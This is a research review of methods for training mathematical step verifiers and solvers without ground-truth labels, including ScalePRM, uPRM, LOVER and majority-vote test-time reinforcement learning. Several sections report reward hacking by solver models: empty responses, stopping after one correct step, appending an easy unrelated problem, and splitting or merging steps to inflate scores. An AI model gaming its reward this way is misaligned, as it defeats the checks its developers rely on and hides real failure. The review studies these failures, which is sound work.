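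Despite this noise, training on the Lean labels considerably improved a small verifier, Qwen3-4B. The table compares the model before training, after training on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, and after the same number of updates on the Lean labels. Each benchmark has its own measure of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Before training | Human step labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
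| LeanPRM's own test set | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The share of 200 proofs on which the verifier labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. Those proofs came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the verifier could score higher by learning to reproduce the pipeline's labels, including its mistakes. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the verifier improved, because people labelled those competition proofs. The Lean labels made almost no difference on ProcessBench, which contains shorter solutions similar to the ones in the human step-labelled data.

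Training the verifier on Lean labels helped only slightly with choosing among proofs. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for random choice.

The method also needs problems already stated in Lean, and the training proofs contain only the kinds of error that Anthropic's Claude models make. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the results don't show whether Lean's labels are better than automatic ones like DeepSeek's. Some of the advantage over the human step labels may also come from training on proofs instead of short solutions.

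## Training step verifiers with no ground truth

DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels came from a verifier already trained on experts' scores. ScalePRM and uPRM train process verifiers without expert scores, step labels or known answers. Their developers also trained versions with ground truth, and comparing the two gives some idea of how much the ground truth helps.

### Sixteen checks and a vote on every step

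Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, took 8,000 mathematics problems and set aside the answers. The open language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times. In each check, Qwen3-32B went through the solution in writing, marked every step as correct or incorrect, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. Each step was labelled with the majority of its 16 marks.

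The vote produces only a list of labels, but a verifier that writes out its checks needs a complete check to learn from. ScalePRM therefore picks, at random, one of the checks whose marks match the vote on every step. In the solution that treats a dozen as ten, suppose 15 checks accept "8 dozen", four accept "80 cookies" and three accept the final answer of 5. The three steps are then labelled correct, incorrect and incorrect, and the selected check must mark them the same way.

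ScalePRM's filtering kept about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions, so it removed few of the uncertain labels that a confidence threshold would remove. A step on which the checks split nine to seven gets the same label as one on which they all agree.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was then trained on the selected checks. One version learned to output only the marks and the final verdict, while another also learned to write a reason for each mark. The table gives both versions' average F1 scores on ProcessBench for different ways of making the labels.

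| How the 32B model checked each solution | Verifier that gives marks only | Verifier that also gives reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution, then revised | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the true answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

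For comparison, GPT-4o scored 61.9 when asked to find the errors itself. On all four sets of problems, voting on every step did slightly better than giving the checker the true answer. For the verifier that gives marks only, the leads ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points.

### How a known answer can mislead the checker

Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker given the true answer focuses on the outcome, accepting flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound steps when it is wrong. In the cookie solution that adds four and two to get 6, a checker given 6 as the true answer may accept the addition. Without the answer, it can use only the reasoning.

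The true answer still seems to have helped overall. The checker appears to have made only one check per solution when it had the answer, and the verifier trained on those checks scored 2.5 points higher than the one trained on single checks made without the answer. The experiment therefore shows that 15 extra checks can replace the answer, at least for this checker. Rahman and colleagues report no version with both the answer and 16 checks, so it is unclear whether the answer would still help when the checker votes over 16 checks.

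To check the automatic labels directly, they also marked 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing those labels. The votes agreed with their marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks.

If each check were wrong on 24% of steps and the 16 checks made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on about 98% of steps. In the audit, the majority matched the annotators on only 89%, which suggests that the checks share many of their mistakes, although some of the disagreements may be the annotators' errors. The audit doesn't cover labels made with the true answer, so it can't confirm the explanation for why the answer misleads.

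The 32B checker is larger and newer than the verifier it helps train, so the method might depend on having a better model to learn from. To test this, Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the checker, so that the same model wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the starting point for the verifier. A single check gave a score of 61.8, and voting on every step gave 65.1. The voting score is only 1.3 points below the result with the 32B checker and the true answer, and it is higher than the 63.9 from a single check by the 32B model.

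This is probably the paper's strongest result, because the model improved without outside help. The untrained 14B model scores 52.2 when asked to criticise solutions, and training on its own voted labels raised that score by about 13 points. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, since ScalePRM's checker saw two worked examples of a good check, and the 52.2 comes from a different prompt.

### Reading a verdict from token probabilities

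*ScalePRM* gets its labels from written checks, while uPRM, the method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, uses the probabilities a language model gives to a single mark. uPRM also starts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trains on the solutions that Lightman and colleagues collected, without using their human labels.

After each step of a solution, the language model predicts a plus sign for "correct" or a minus sign for "incorrect". Let p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ be the probabilities of these marks after step t, scaled to add up to 1. If the solution has T steps, the score for the claim that step j contains the first error is

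S(j) = Σ_(t<j) log p_t⁺ + log p_j⁻.

The claim that there is no error corresponds to j = T + 1, and its score is the sum of log p_t⁺ over all T steps.

For example, suppose that for the cookie solution that treats a dozen as ten, the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.4 after the second, and 0.7 after the third if the first two steps both have plus signs. The score for an error in the second step is log 0.9 + log 0.6 = −0.62, while the score for no error is log 0.9 + log 0.4 + log 0.7 = −1.38. The scores for an error in the first or third step are −2.30 and −2.23, so the second step is the most plausible place for the first error.

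The paper's baseline has a judge choose the highest-scoring position for each solution separately. uPRM instead joins about 13 solutions, each with a candidate set of marks, into one text and scores them together. The marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. If the candidate marks follow a consistent standard, the later marks become easier to predict and the joint score rises.

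The verifier is a copy of the same language model with a small number of added parameters. For each solution, it outputs a probability for every possible position of the first error. Training samples one position per solution, computes the joint score of the whole set and uses reinforcement learning to maximise

E[S(j₁, …, j_N)] + (γ/N) Σ_n H(p_n),

where N is the number of solutions, S(j₁, …, j_N) is their average score when judged together, p_n is the verifier's distribution over positions in solution n and H is its entropy.

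The entropy term has the opposite sign to the one Grandvalet and Bengio used. It rewards uncertainty, because the score alone would push the verifier to put all its probability on one position. The entropy fell almost to zero by training step 400 at γ = 1, while the predictions stayed close to uniform at γ = 9. The researchers chose γ = 3 from the training curves, which doesn't require labels.

Joint scoring is important because it can change which position the verifier gives the highest probability. If the method scored each solution separately, the distribution that maximises the objective would be proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). At γ = 1, this is the language model's own distribution, which in the example is 0.10, 0.54, 0.11 and 0.25. Other values of γ would make the verifier more or less confident, but the most probable position would stay the same. The verifier would therefore copy the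 judge it started from, apart from whatever it gained by generalising across solutions.

### When every solution gets the same label

Joint scoring can also favour labels that carry no information about the solutions. If the text marks every step of 12 solutions as correct with a plus sign, the language model gives the next plus sign a high probability whatever the step contains. The joint score can therefore be very high when every solution is labelled "no error", or when every solution is labelled "first error in step 1".

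A penalty corrects for this. Each solution has a weight W_n = 1 + log √(T_n + 1), where T_n is its number of steps, so longer solutions count slightly more. The penalty adds up the weights of all solutions labelled either "no error" or "error in step 1". If the total exceeds 75% of the combined weight of the set, the excess counts against the score.

For a set of 12 solutions with eight steps each, every weight is 1 + log 3 = 2.10. Nine solutions can have these labels without penalty. If all 12 have them, the excess is 3 × 2.10 = 6.3, which lowers the average score by 0.52.

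Instead of labels, the penalty relies on the assumption that no more than three quarters of the solutions in a set are free of errors. If more are, the correct labelling incurs the penalty. The researchers describe it as a weak safeguard against collapse, and changing the 75% limit made no significant difference to their results. But anyone using uPRM on much easier questions, where nearly every solution is right, would need to reconsider the limit.

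### How well uPRM finds errors

The table compares uPRM with the judge that scores each solution separately, using the same model and prompt. The last column shows the same model's score when it writes out a critique, as listed by Rahman and colleagues.

| ProcessBench problems | Single-solution judge | uPRM | Same model writing a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
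| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.2 |

uPRM is much better than the judge it grew out of, and it improves most on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the judge. That still leaves about two thirds of the errors unfound.

However, the untrained model does better than uPRM on every set of problems when it writes out its reasoning first. uPRM seems to recover much, but not all, of the accuracy that the untrained model loses by answering with a single mark. It needs less compute to use, because it scores a whole solution in one pass.

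The researchers accept that uPRM may lag behind the best supervised verifiers at locating errors, but argue that it remains competitive in practical uses of verifiers. In one best-of-8 test, uPRM chose among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics. Averaged over three benchmarks, it picked a correct solution for 60.1% of the questions. A verifier with the same design and the same solutions, but trained on the human labels, did so for 60.0%.

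This test barely separates verifiers. All ten in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although perfect selection would have reached 69.1%. The ten include one verifier that scores 26.6 on ProcessBench and another that scores 73.5, so a tie between uPRM and its supervised counterpart on this test doesn't show that human labels add nothing.

Tests with weaker solvers were more informative. The very small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with one attempt and 31.7% with 256 candidate answers and uPRM. Using uPRM's step scores to guide a search worked best, beating a majority vote by 6.9 percentage points. With larger solvers, the majority vote was much harder to beat, and the same search did worse than simpler methods.

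### Rules of logical consistency

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, instead use the fact that correct verdicts can't contradict one another. Their method, LOVER, judges whole solutions rather than steps. It runs each solution through a language model twice, once with "This is a true answer" appended and once with "This is a false answer", and reads the model's internal activations each time. A small network turns these activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the first statement is true and p⁻ that the second is.

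Training uses ten or so solutions to each question and three rules:

- A solution can't be both true and false. The loss includes (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and min(p⁺, p⁻)², which keeps them from both settling at 0.5.
- Solutions with the same final answer are equally likely to be right, so the loss includes the squared differences between their probabilities.
- Exactly one of the different final answers is right. The loss makes the probabilities of the different answers add up to 1, and an entropy term makes one of them stand out.

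As with uPRM, training can produce a useless network if a rule is left out. Without the third rule, the network tends to label every solution true. Without the first, it tends to give both statements the same probability. In the main ablation, the third rule had the largest effect on accuracy and the second had the smallest. Wang, Sun and colleagues note that the second rule is not quite right, since two solutions with the same answer may differ in whether their reasoning is sound.

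The third rule also helps with the sign problem in agreement-based methods. If there are three or more different answers, swapping "true" and "false" throughout would make two or more of them right, which breaks the rule. But the rules don't determine which answer is right. If the solver's answers to the cookie problem are 6, 5 and 96, a network that labels only 5 as true satisfies all three rules as well as one that labels only 6 as true. LOVER works to the extent that correctness is the easiest consistent pattern to find in the activations.

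The third rule also assumes that at least one sampled answer is right. In support, Wang, Sun and colleagues report that ten samples from Qwen-2.5 contained a correct answer for about 91% of GSM8K questions. The assumption would fail more often on harder questions, and training would then push the network towards classifying a wrong answer as true.

To choose an answer, LOVER adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach it, which is in effect a weighted majority vote. Across three solvers and four benchmarks, the plain majority vote averaged 60.3%, LOVER 63.6% and the same network trained on known answers 65.6%. LOVER achieved about three fifths of the gain from training on known answers. The paper describes LOVER's accuracy as about 95% of the supervised level, which makes the method look stronger than it is, because the majority vote alone reaches 92% of that level. When LOVER used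 only the highest-scoring solution, it averaged 59.1%, slightly below the majority vote.

Unlike the other two methods, LOVER has results outside mathematics. The benchmarks included HotpotQA, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The gains there were generally smaller, and on HotpotQA majority vote did slightly better than LOVER for one of the three solvers.

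### Training solvers with these verifiers

Rahman and colleagues also used ScalePRM's verifiers to provide rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if the verifier's final verdict was "yes". A comparison run instead rewarded solutions that matched the true answer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, first with a single attempt per question and then averaged over 16 attempts.

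| Reward | Single attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Match with the true answer | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Verifier that gives marks only | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Verifier that also gives reasons | 47.4 | 45.2 |

Rewards from the verifier with written reasons produced a better solver than rewards from the true answers did. On two of the six benchmarks, both short competition papers, the lead was a single problem, worth 3.3 points. But the lead is about as large when averaged over 16 attempts, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky answers. In a separate control run, rewards decided by coin toss left accuracy unchanged, so training alone doesn't explain the gain.

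The verifier that was better at finding errors worked less well as a reward. The marks-only version scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and 44.1 when used as a reward, while the version that also writes reasons scored 65.7 and 47.4. Writing out the reasons may make the final verdict more accurate or harder to exploit, which ProcessBench doesn't measure. This is more likely than Rahman and colleagues' explanation that written reasons provide richer feedback, because the solver never sees the reasons and receives only a yes or no.

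A verifier could plausibly be a better reward than ground truth because it can reject solutions that are right by luck. It may also transfer some of the 32B checker's knowledge. The result for the 14B checker covers only error detection, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in solver training would remain without the larger model.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes a better-controlled comparison by testing uPRM against its counterpart trained on human labels. With both verifiers, the solver's reward was approximately the lowest score of any step in its solution. Solvers trained on harder problems from MATH for 532 iterations, with three runs for each combination. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

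| Solver | True answers as reward | Verifier trained on human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, before reward hacking | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Hacked within 50 iterations | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Hacked after about 30 iterations | 48.6, before reward hacking |

With uPRM, both specialised mathematics models finished training without signs of reward hacking. The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit uPRM, but only after about 100 iterations. The figures marked "before reward hacking" come from the last usable saved version of the solver, which a developer could find only by noticing when training had gone wrong.

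The solvers also exploited the two verifiers differently. The one trained on human labels gave empty or nearly empty responses a fairly high score, about 0.65, and the solvers learned to write nothing. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which earned scores of 0.94 to 0.99. Such a solution is unfinished but contains no wrong step, so a verifier that only detects errors would not penalize it.

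To find out why, the researchers trained another verifier with ordinary supervised training, but on uPRM's labels instead of human ones. Solvers no longer exploited it with empty responses, and instead packed a complete solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to explain the difference better than the training procedure does. The researchers say it remains unclear what makes uPRM's labels harder to exploit.

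Adding a second reward based on the true answers for 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent reward hacking. For the smallest solver, the verifier trained on human labels failed earlier with the second reward than without it.

### How solvers exploited ScalePRM

Rahman and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking. The most damaging appeared when they did not restrict the response format. The solver failed the assigned problem, then added an easy one and solved it correctly. The verifier judged the added problem and gave the response the maximum score. In one example, the question asked for a time in minutes. The solver answered with a walking speed, then multiplied a small matrix by a number and received a reward of 1.

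With the two process verifiers, rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The researchers fixed this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. Such a fix depends on someone noticing the problem, which the researchers could do because they had test questions with known answers.

The other two kinds came from rewarding individual steps. One formula was

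0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y,

where k of the solution's n steps are correct according to the verifier, and y is 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A failed solution with one wrong step out of four earns 0.30. If the solver splits the correct steps until there are nine of them and still has one wrong step, it earns 0.36 for the same mathematics. Solvers soon learned to do this. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270 and reached the same answer.

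Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Solvers responded by putting the entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward if the verifier accepted it.

Step marks were more useful for deciding which parts of a solution to reinforce. Rahman and colleagues' best method strengthened only the correct steps of successful solutions and weakened only the incorrect steps of failed ones. It reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, versus 41.1% when the final verdict applied equally to every step. But it also encouraged extra steps unless the reward penalized them, because the verifier missed more errors in longer solutions.

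A control run tested whether the verifier was necessary. It rewarded the solver whenever its answer matched the most common answer among its own 16 solutions. At first the solver improved about as fast as it did with true answers, but after 150 steps it collapsed and gave the same wrong answer every time. In ScalePRM, the votes come from a separate model before the solver's training begins, so the solver can't change them by making its own answers agree. It can earn undeserved reward only by finding solutions that the finished verifier misjudges.

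### Whether the labels were really absent

ScalePRM and uPRM add no ground truth, but the language models they start from may already have been trained on some. Companies commonly train such models on human demonstrations and on mathematics problems with known answers. The uPRM researchers point out that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was not trained on step labels, but it may still have learned from final answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues observe that verifiers trained from known answers can enrich a training target without changing its original source. Similarly, the targets in ScalePRM and uPRM may originally come from ground truth used in the base models' earlier training.

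If so, these methods would mostly bring out an ability to judge mathematics that the models had already learned from labelled data. That would still save the cost of new labels. But the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody had answers to train the base model on, and where its checks could agree on the same mistakes. The experiment with the 14B checker rules out help from a larger model but not from earlier training, so it doesn't settle this. Both methods have been tested only on mathematics, where such training is especially common.

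A small set of known answers still seems worth having. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained a verifier, TIPS, on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong. Its ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 when it started from an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, and from 60.3 to 85.2 when it started from one trained to reason at length. ScalePRM's 14B model gained about 13 points from its own labels on some 64,000 solutions. TIPS gained about as much with the ordinary model, using a twentieth as many solutions and starting from a higher score. This comparison is rough because the base models differ.

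Step labels can be even more effective when the verifier starts from a model that already reasons well. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, on just 1,000 written checks and no unlabelled questions. To produce these checks, they had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write many checks of solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, then kept only those whose step marks all matched the human labels. This filtering used about 8,000 step labels.

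The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 85.7 on the Omni-MATH part, compared with 72.8 and 67.8 for the same model before training. It also outperformed a verifier built on the same model and trained on 712,000 human step labels, which gave marks without written reasoning. These scores appear to measure only whether the verdict on the whole solution is right, and random guessing would score 39.1 and 32.7. For finding the first wrong step, the TIPS paper reports an average of 59.1 for ThinkPRM over all four sets of problems, compared with 67.5 for ScalePRM and 48.4 for uPRM.

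Part of ThinkPRM's improvement came from learning to finish its checks. Before training, 13% to 19% of the 14B model's checks ended without a usable verdict, often because the model repeated itself or tried to solve the problem from scratch. After training, about 2% did. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the share fell from more than half to about 2%, and the score rose by more than 70 points. A model can learn to finish its checks from any well-formed examples, even if their verdicts are wrong. Some of ScalePRM's gain over the untrained 14B model may have the same cause, which would help explain why even labels from a single check raised its score so much.

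But accurate step labels also made a difference. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues compared two ways of filtering a larger set of checks. One kept 65,000 checks whose marks all matched the human step labels, and the other kept 128,000 whose verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer. The verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a solver's search. ScalePRM's vote filters checks similarly without human labels, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the 16 checks share. A few thousand human step labels could reveal such mistakes, although neither paper tests using them alongside the vote.

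## When the majority answer stands in for the truth

In ScalePRM, a separate model votes on the labels before the solver begins to train. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses the majority vote among the solver's own answers during training. It accepts a solution if the final answer matches that majority, and it uses no known answers or trained verifier.

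For each question, the solver generates 64 solutions, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then trains the solver on 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The method is called "test-time" because the solver trains on the test questions, without their answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, highlight an original result in which TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The solver's average single-attempt accuracy also ended above the original 66.4%, so it had learned to do more than reproduce its initial majority answers.

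### How a wrong answer wins the vote

Suppose a solver gives the right answer to the cookie problem, 6, in 35% of its samples. In 45% it treats a dozen as ten and answers 5, and the other 20% are scattered over many different answers. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong label. The answer 5 wins about 67% of the time with 16 samples, about 80% with 64, and 96% with 256.

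Training then makes the wrong answer more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what would happen if training on one fixed label ran until it converged. If a share p of solutions ends in the majority answer, the new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the previous model. The table applies this formula to the cookie problem with β = 1, assuming that 5 wins every vote.

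| Round of training | Wrong answer (5) | Right answer (6) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

A real update moves only part of the way, so the change takes more steps. But the votes become more one-sided during training. After the first round in the table, the answer 5 would win a vote of 16 about 99% of the time. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the share approaches 100%.

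A chance result in an early vote can reverse the process. With 16 samples, the answer 6 wins the first vote about a third of the time, and one round of training on that label would raise its share to 59% and cut the share of 5 to 28%. With 256 samples, 6 hardly ever wins the first vote.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, express the same point in a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the solver's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the sampled vote picks the less probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

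U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

V shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but B doesn't change. The formula also fits the cookie problem closely, because the scattered answers almost never win. B = 1 in that problem, so reducing V from 33% to 4% raises the chance of a wrong label from 67% to 96%. If 6 had been the more probable answer, the same extra samples would have reduced that chance from 33% to 4%.

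### Random and systematic errors

The damage wrong labels do depends on how they arise. Random errors are independent of the content of the solutions and of one another. Systematic errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for long solutions, and push the solver in the same direction on many questions. Self-reinforcing errors arise when the solver being trained also makes the labels, so each update changes later labels.

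Wilson and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors. They took solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 636 questions and calculated the direction in which one training update would move the model, first with the true labels and then with some of them flipped. They flipped labels either at random or on the longest right solutions and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely each resulting direction matched the one from the true labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. A correction for sampling noise can push the estimates slightly above 1.

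| Labels flipped (approximate) | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random label flips at a rate ε multiply the solver's expected update by 1 − 2ε. At a 30% flip rate, the expected update still points in the right direction but is only 40% as large. The noise from the flips largely averages out across a batch. If 64 questions each contribute an unrelated error of length 1, the errors add up to a length of about 8, compared with 64 if they all point the same way.

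Majority voting resembled the random case. It gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the solutions, and the direction of its update had a similarity of 0.997 to the true one. Results were similar for all five models tested. A vote can be wrong in the same way every time on one question, but its errors on different questions had almost nothing in common.

The table of shares above treats the cookie question in isolation, but a real batch contains many questions, and any one of them accounts for less than 1% of the change in its own answers. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the combined update would still make right answers more probable on 82% of those 76 questions. If the rest of the batch rewards careful arithmetic, the solver may learn to count a dozen as 12 despite the label on the cookie question.

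The two kinds of label still led to different solvers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, once with majority votes as labels and once with true answers. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes therefore mostly taught the solver to give its majority answer more reliably.

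In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher kind of error by replacing some of the known answers with the solver's own most common wrong answer. They trained on 2,048 questions. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most solvers did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models got worse in mathematics and science once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

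When Llama was trained on mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was memorising answers, right or wrong. Its written reasoning also often failed to support its final answer. Qwen had seen much more mathematics before this training, which suggests that a solver tolerates bad labels better when it already has sound methods that the right labels can strengthen.

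A language model acting as a judge can also make systematic errors. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a judge marking each response against a list of criteria. They tried up to 12 judges, then had three stronger models grade the trained Qwen3 models.

With Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, as the judge, the resulting solvers scored on average 1 point below those from the best judge in each setting. Its grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading by the stronger models would have. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. A rule that favoured even cheaper judges lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on one set of medical questions.

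Very poor judges did harm. LFM2 24B had an F1 score of only 0.54 for agreement with the stronger models on hard medical questions, and the smallest solver trained with it ended well below its starting score. But agreement doesn't fully explain the results. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 on these questions. The 8-billion-parameter solver trained with Gemma was among the best, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B, the same model it had started from, ended below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues don't explain this failure. Perhaps a judge tends to overlook the mistakes it would make itself, which are also the mistakes that a solver built from the same model makes most often.

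### Collapse when the solver makes its own labels

He and colleagues followed majority-vote training for much longer than Wilson and colleagues did. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first the solver did at least as well as one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its samples agreed more and more often on wrong answers.

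They tried to prevent this by adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for departing from the original model. Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. In ScalePRM's control run with majority votes, the collapse came after 150 steps.

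Rewards based on the solver's confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, since every extra word lowers the product of probabilities. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, probably because it depends only on the final answer and doesn't directly reward changes in wording.

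The choice of solver also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A model of the same size and family as Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model will benefit from reinforcement learning. They say the test needs no ground truth, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers, so finding that step requires true answers.

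Rahman and colleagues found majority voting even less dependable. In their runs with 1,024 questions, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while in science, but after 500 steps it collapsed to a single output. The conditions were also more favourable than they would be with truly unlabelled questions, because the researchers had used known answers to keep only questions that the solver got right at least once and wrong at least once in 16 attempts.

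Majority voting did work for Llama-3.2-3B when the model was trained, before reinforcement learning, on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. Adding 52 billion words and symbols of mathematical text before this training improved the results further. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not help. The successful runs therefore relied on known answers at an earlier stage.

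Harder questions increase the risk of collapse. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of majority answers that were wrong rose sharply with difficulty on three benchmarks. The benefit of TTRL fell accordingly. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TTRL raised accuracy from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest fifth.

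Wang and colleagues ran TTRL-style training with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult competition. The model's initial accuracy was 0.8%, and almost none of the majority-vote labels were right at any stage of training. The share of samples agreeing with the majority still rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

That run shows the risk, but it is not typical of the paper's results. Across five models and six benchmarks, standard TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. A method that rewarded confidence instead of agreement collapsed in 11.

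### Small sets of questions

TTRL often does well partly because test sets tend to be small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Accuracy remained stable with 128 or fewer questions, but the solver collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 questions also moved the solver's outputs only about half as far from the original model's as training on 512 did.

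They suggest that a small set leads the solver to memorise a few answers without changing how it reasons in general. A simpler cause may also contribute. This kind of reinforcement learning compares each solution with the others to the same question, so once all the samples agree, they all get the same reward and the question no longer changes the model. A small set can reach that point quickly, and then little remains to drive a collapse.

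He and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the solver had settled on wrong answers to these questions and none of the voted labels were right, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved. This result is compatible with the AIME 2025 collapse because the two experiments tested their solvers on different kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues used the questions their solver had trained on, where learning the wrong answers is bound to reduce accuracy, while He and colleagues used questions outside the training set.

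Wilson and colleagues also saw training on some questions improve answers to others. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on other questions, the majority answer was correct for 13 of these 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

### Why tolerance and collapse are compatible

The experiments differ most obviously in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps of 256 questions, or about 5,000 questions. The longest run by He and colleagues covered about 68,000, counting repeats. Errors that are harmless in one update can build up over many. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in successive updates were slightly related, and that their sum grew a little faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. They also noticed that the solver's outputs became much more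 varied after step 15, but did not study that stage.

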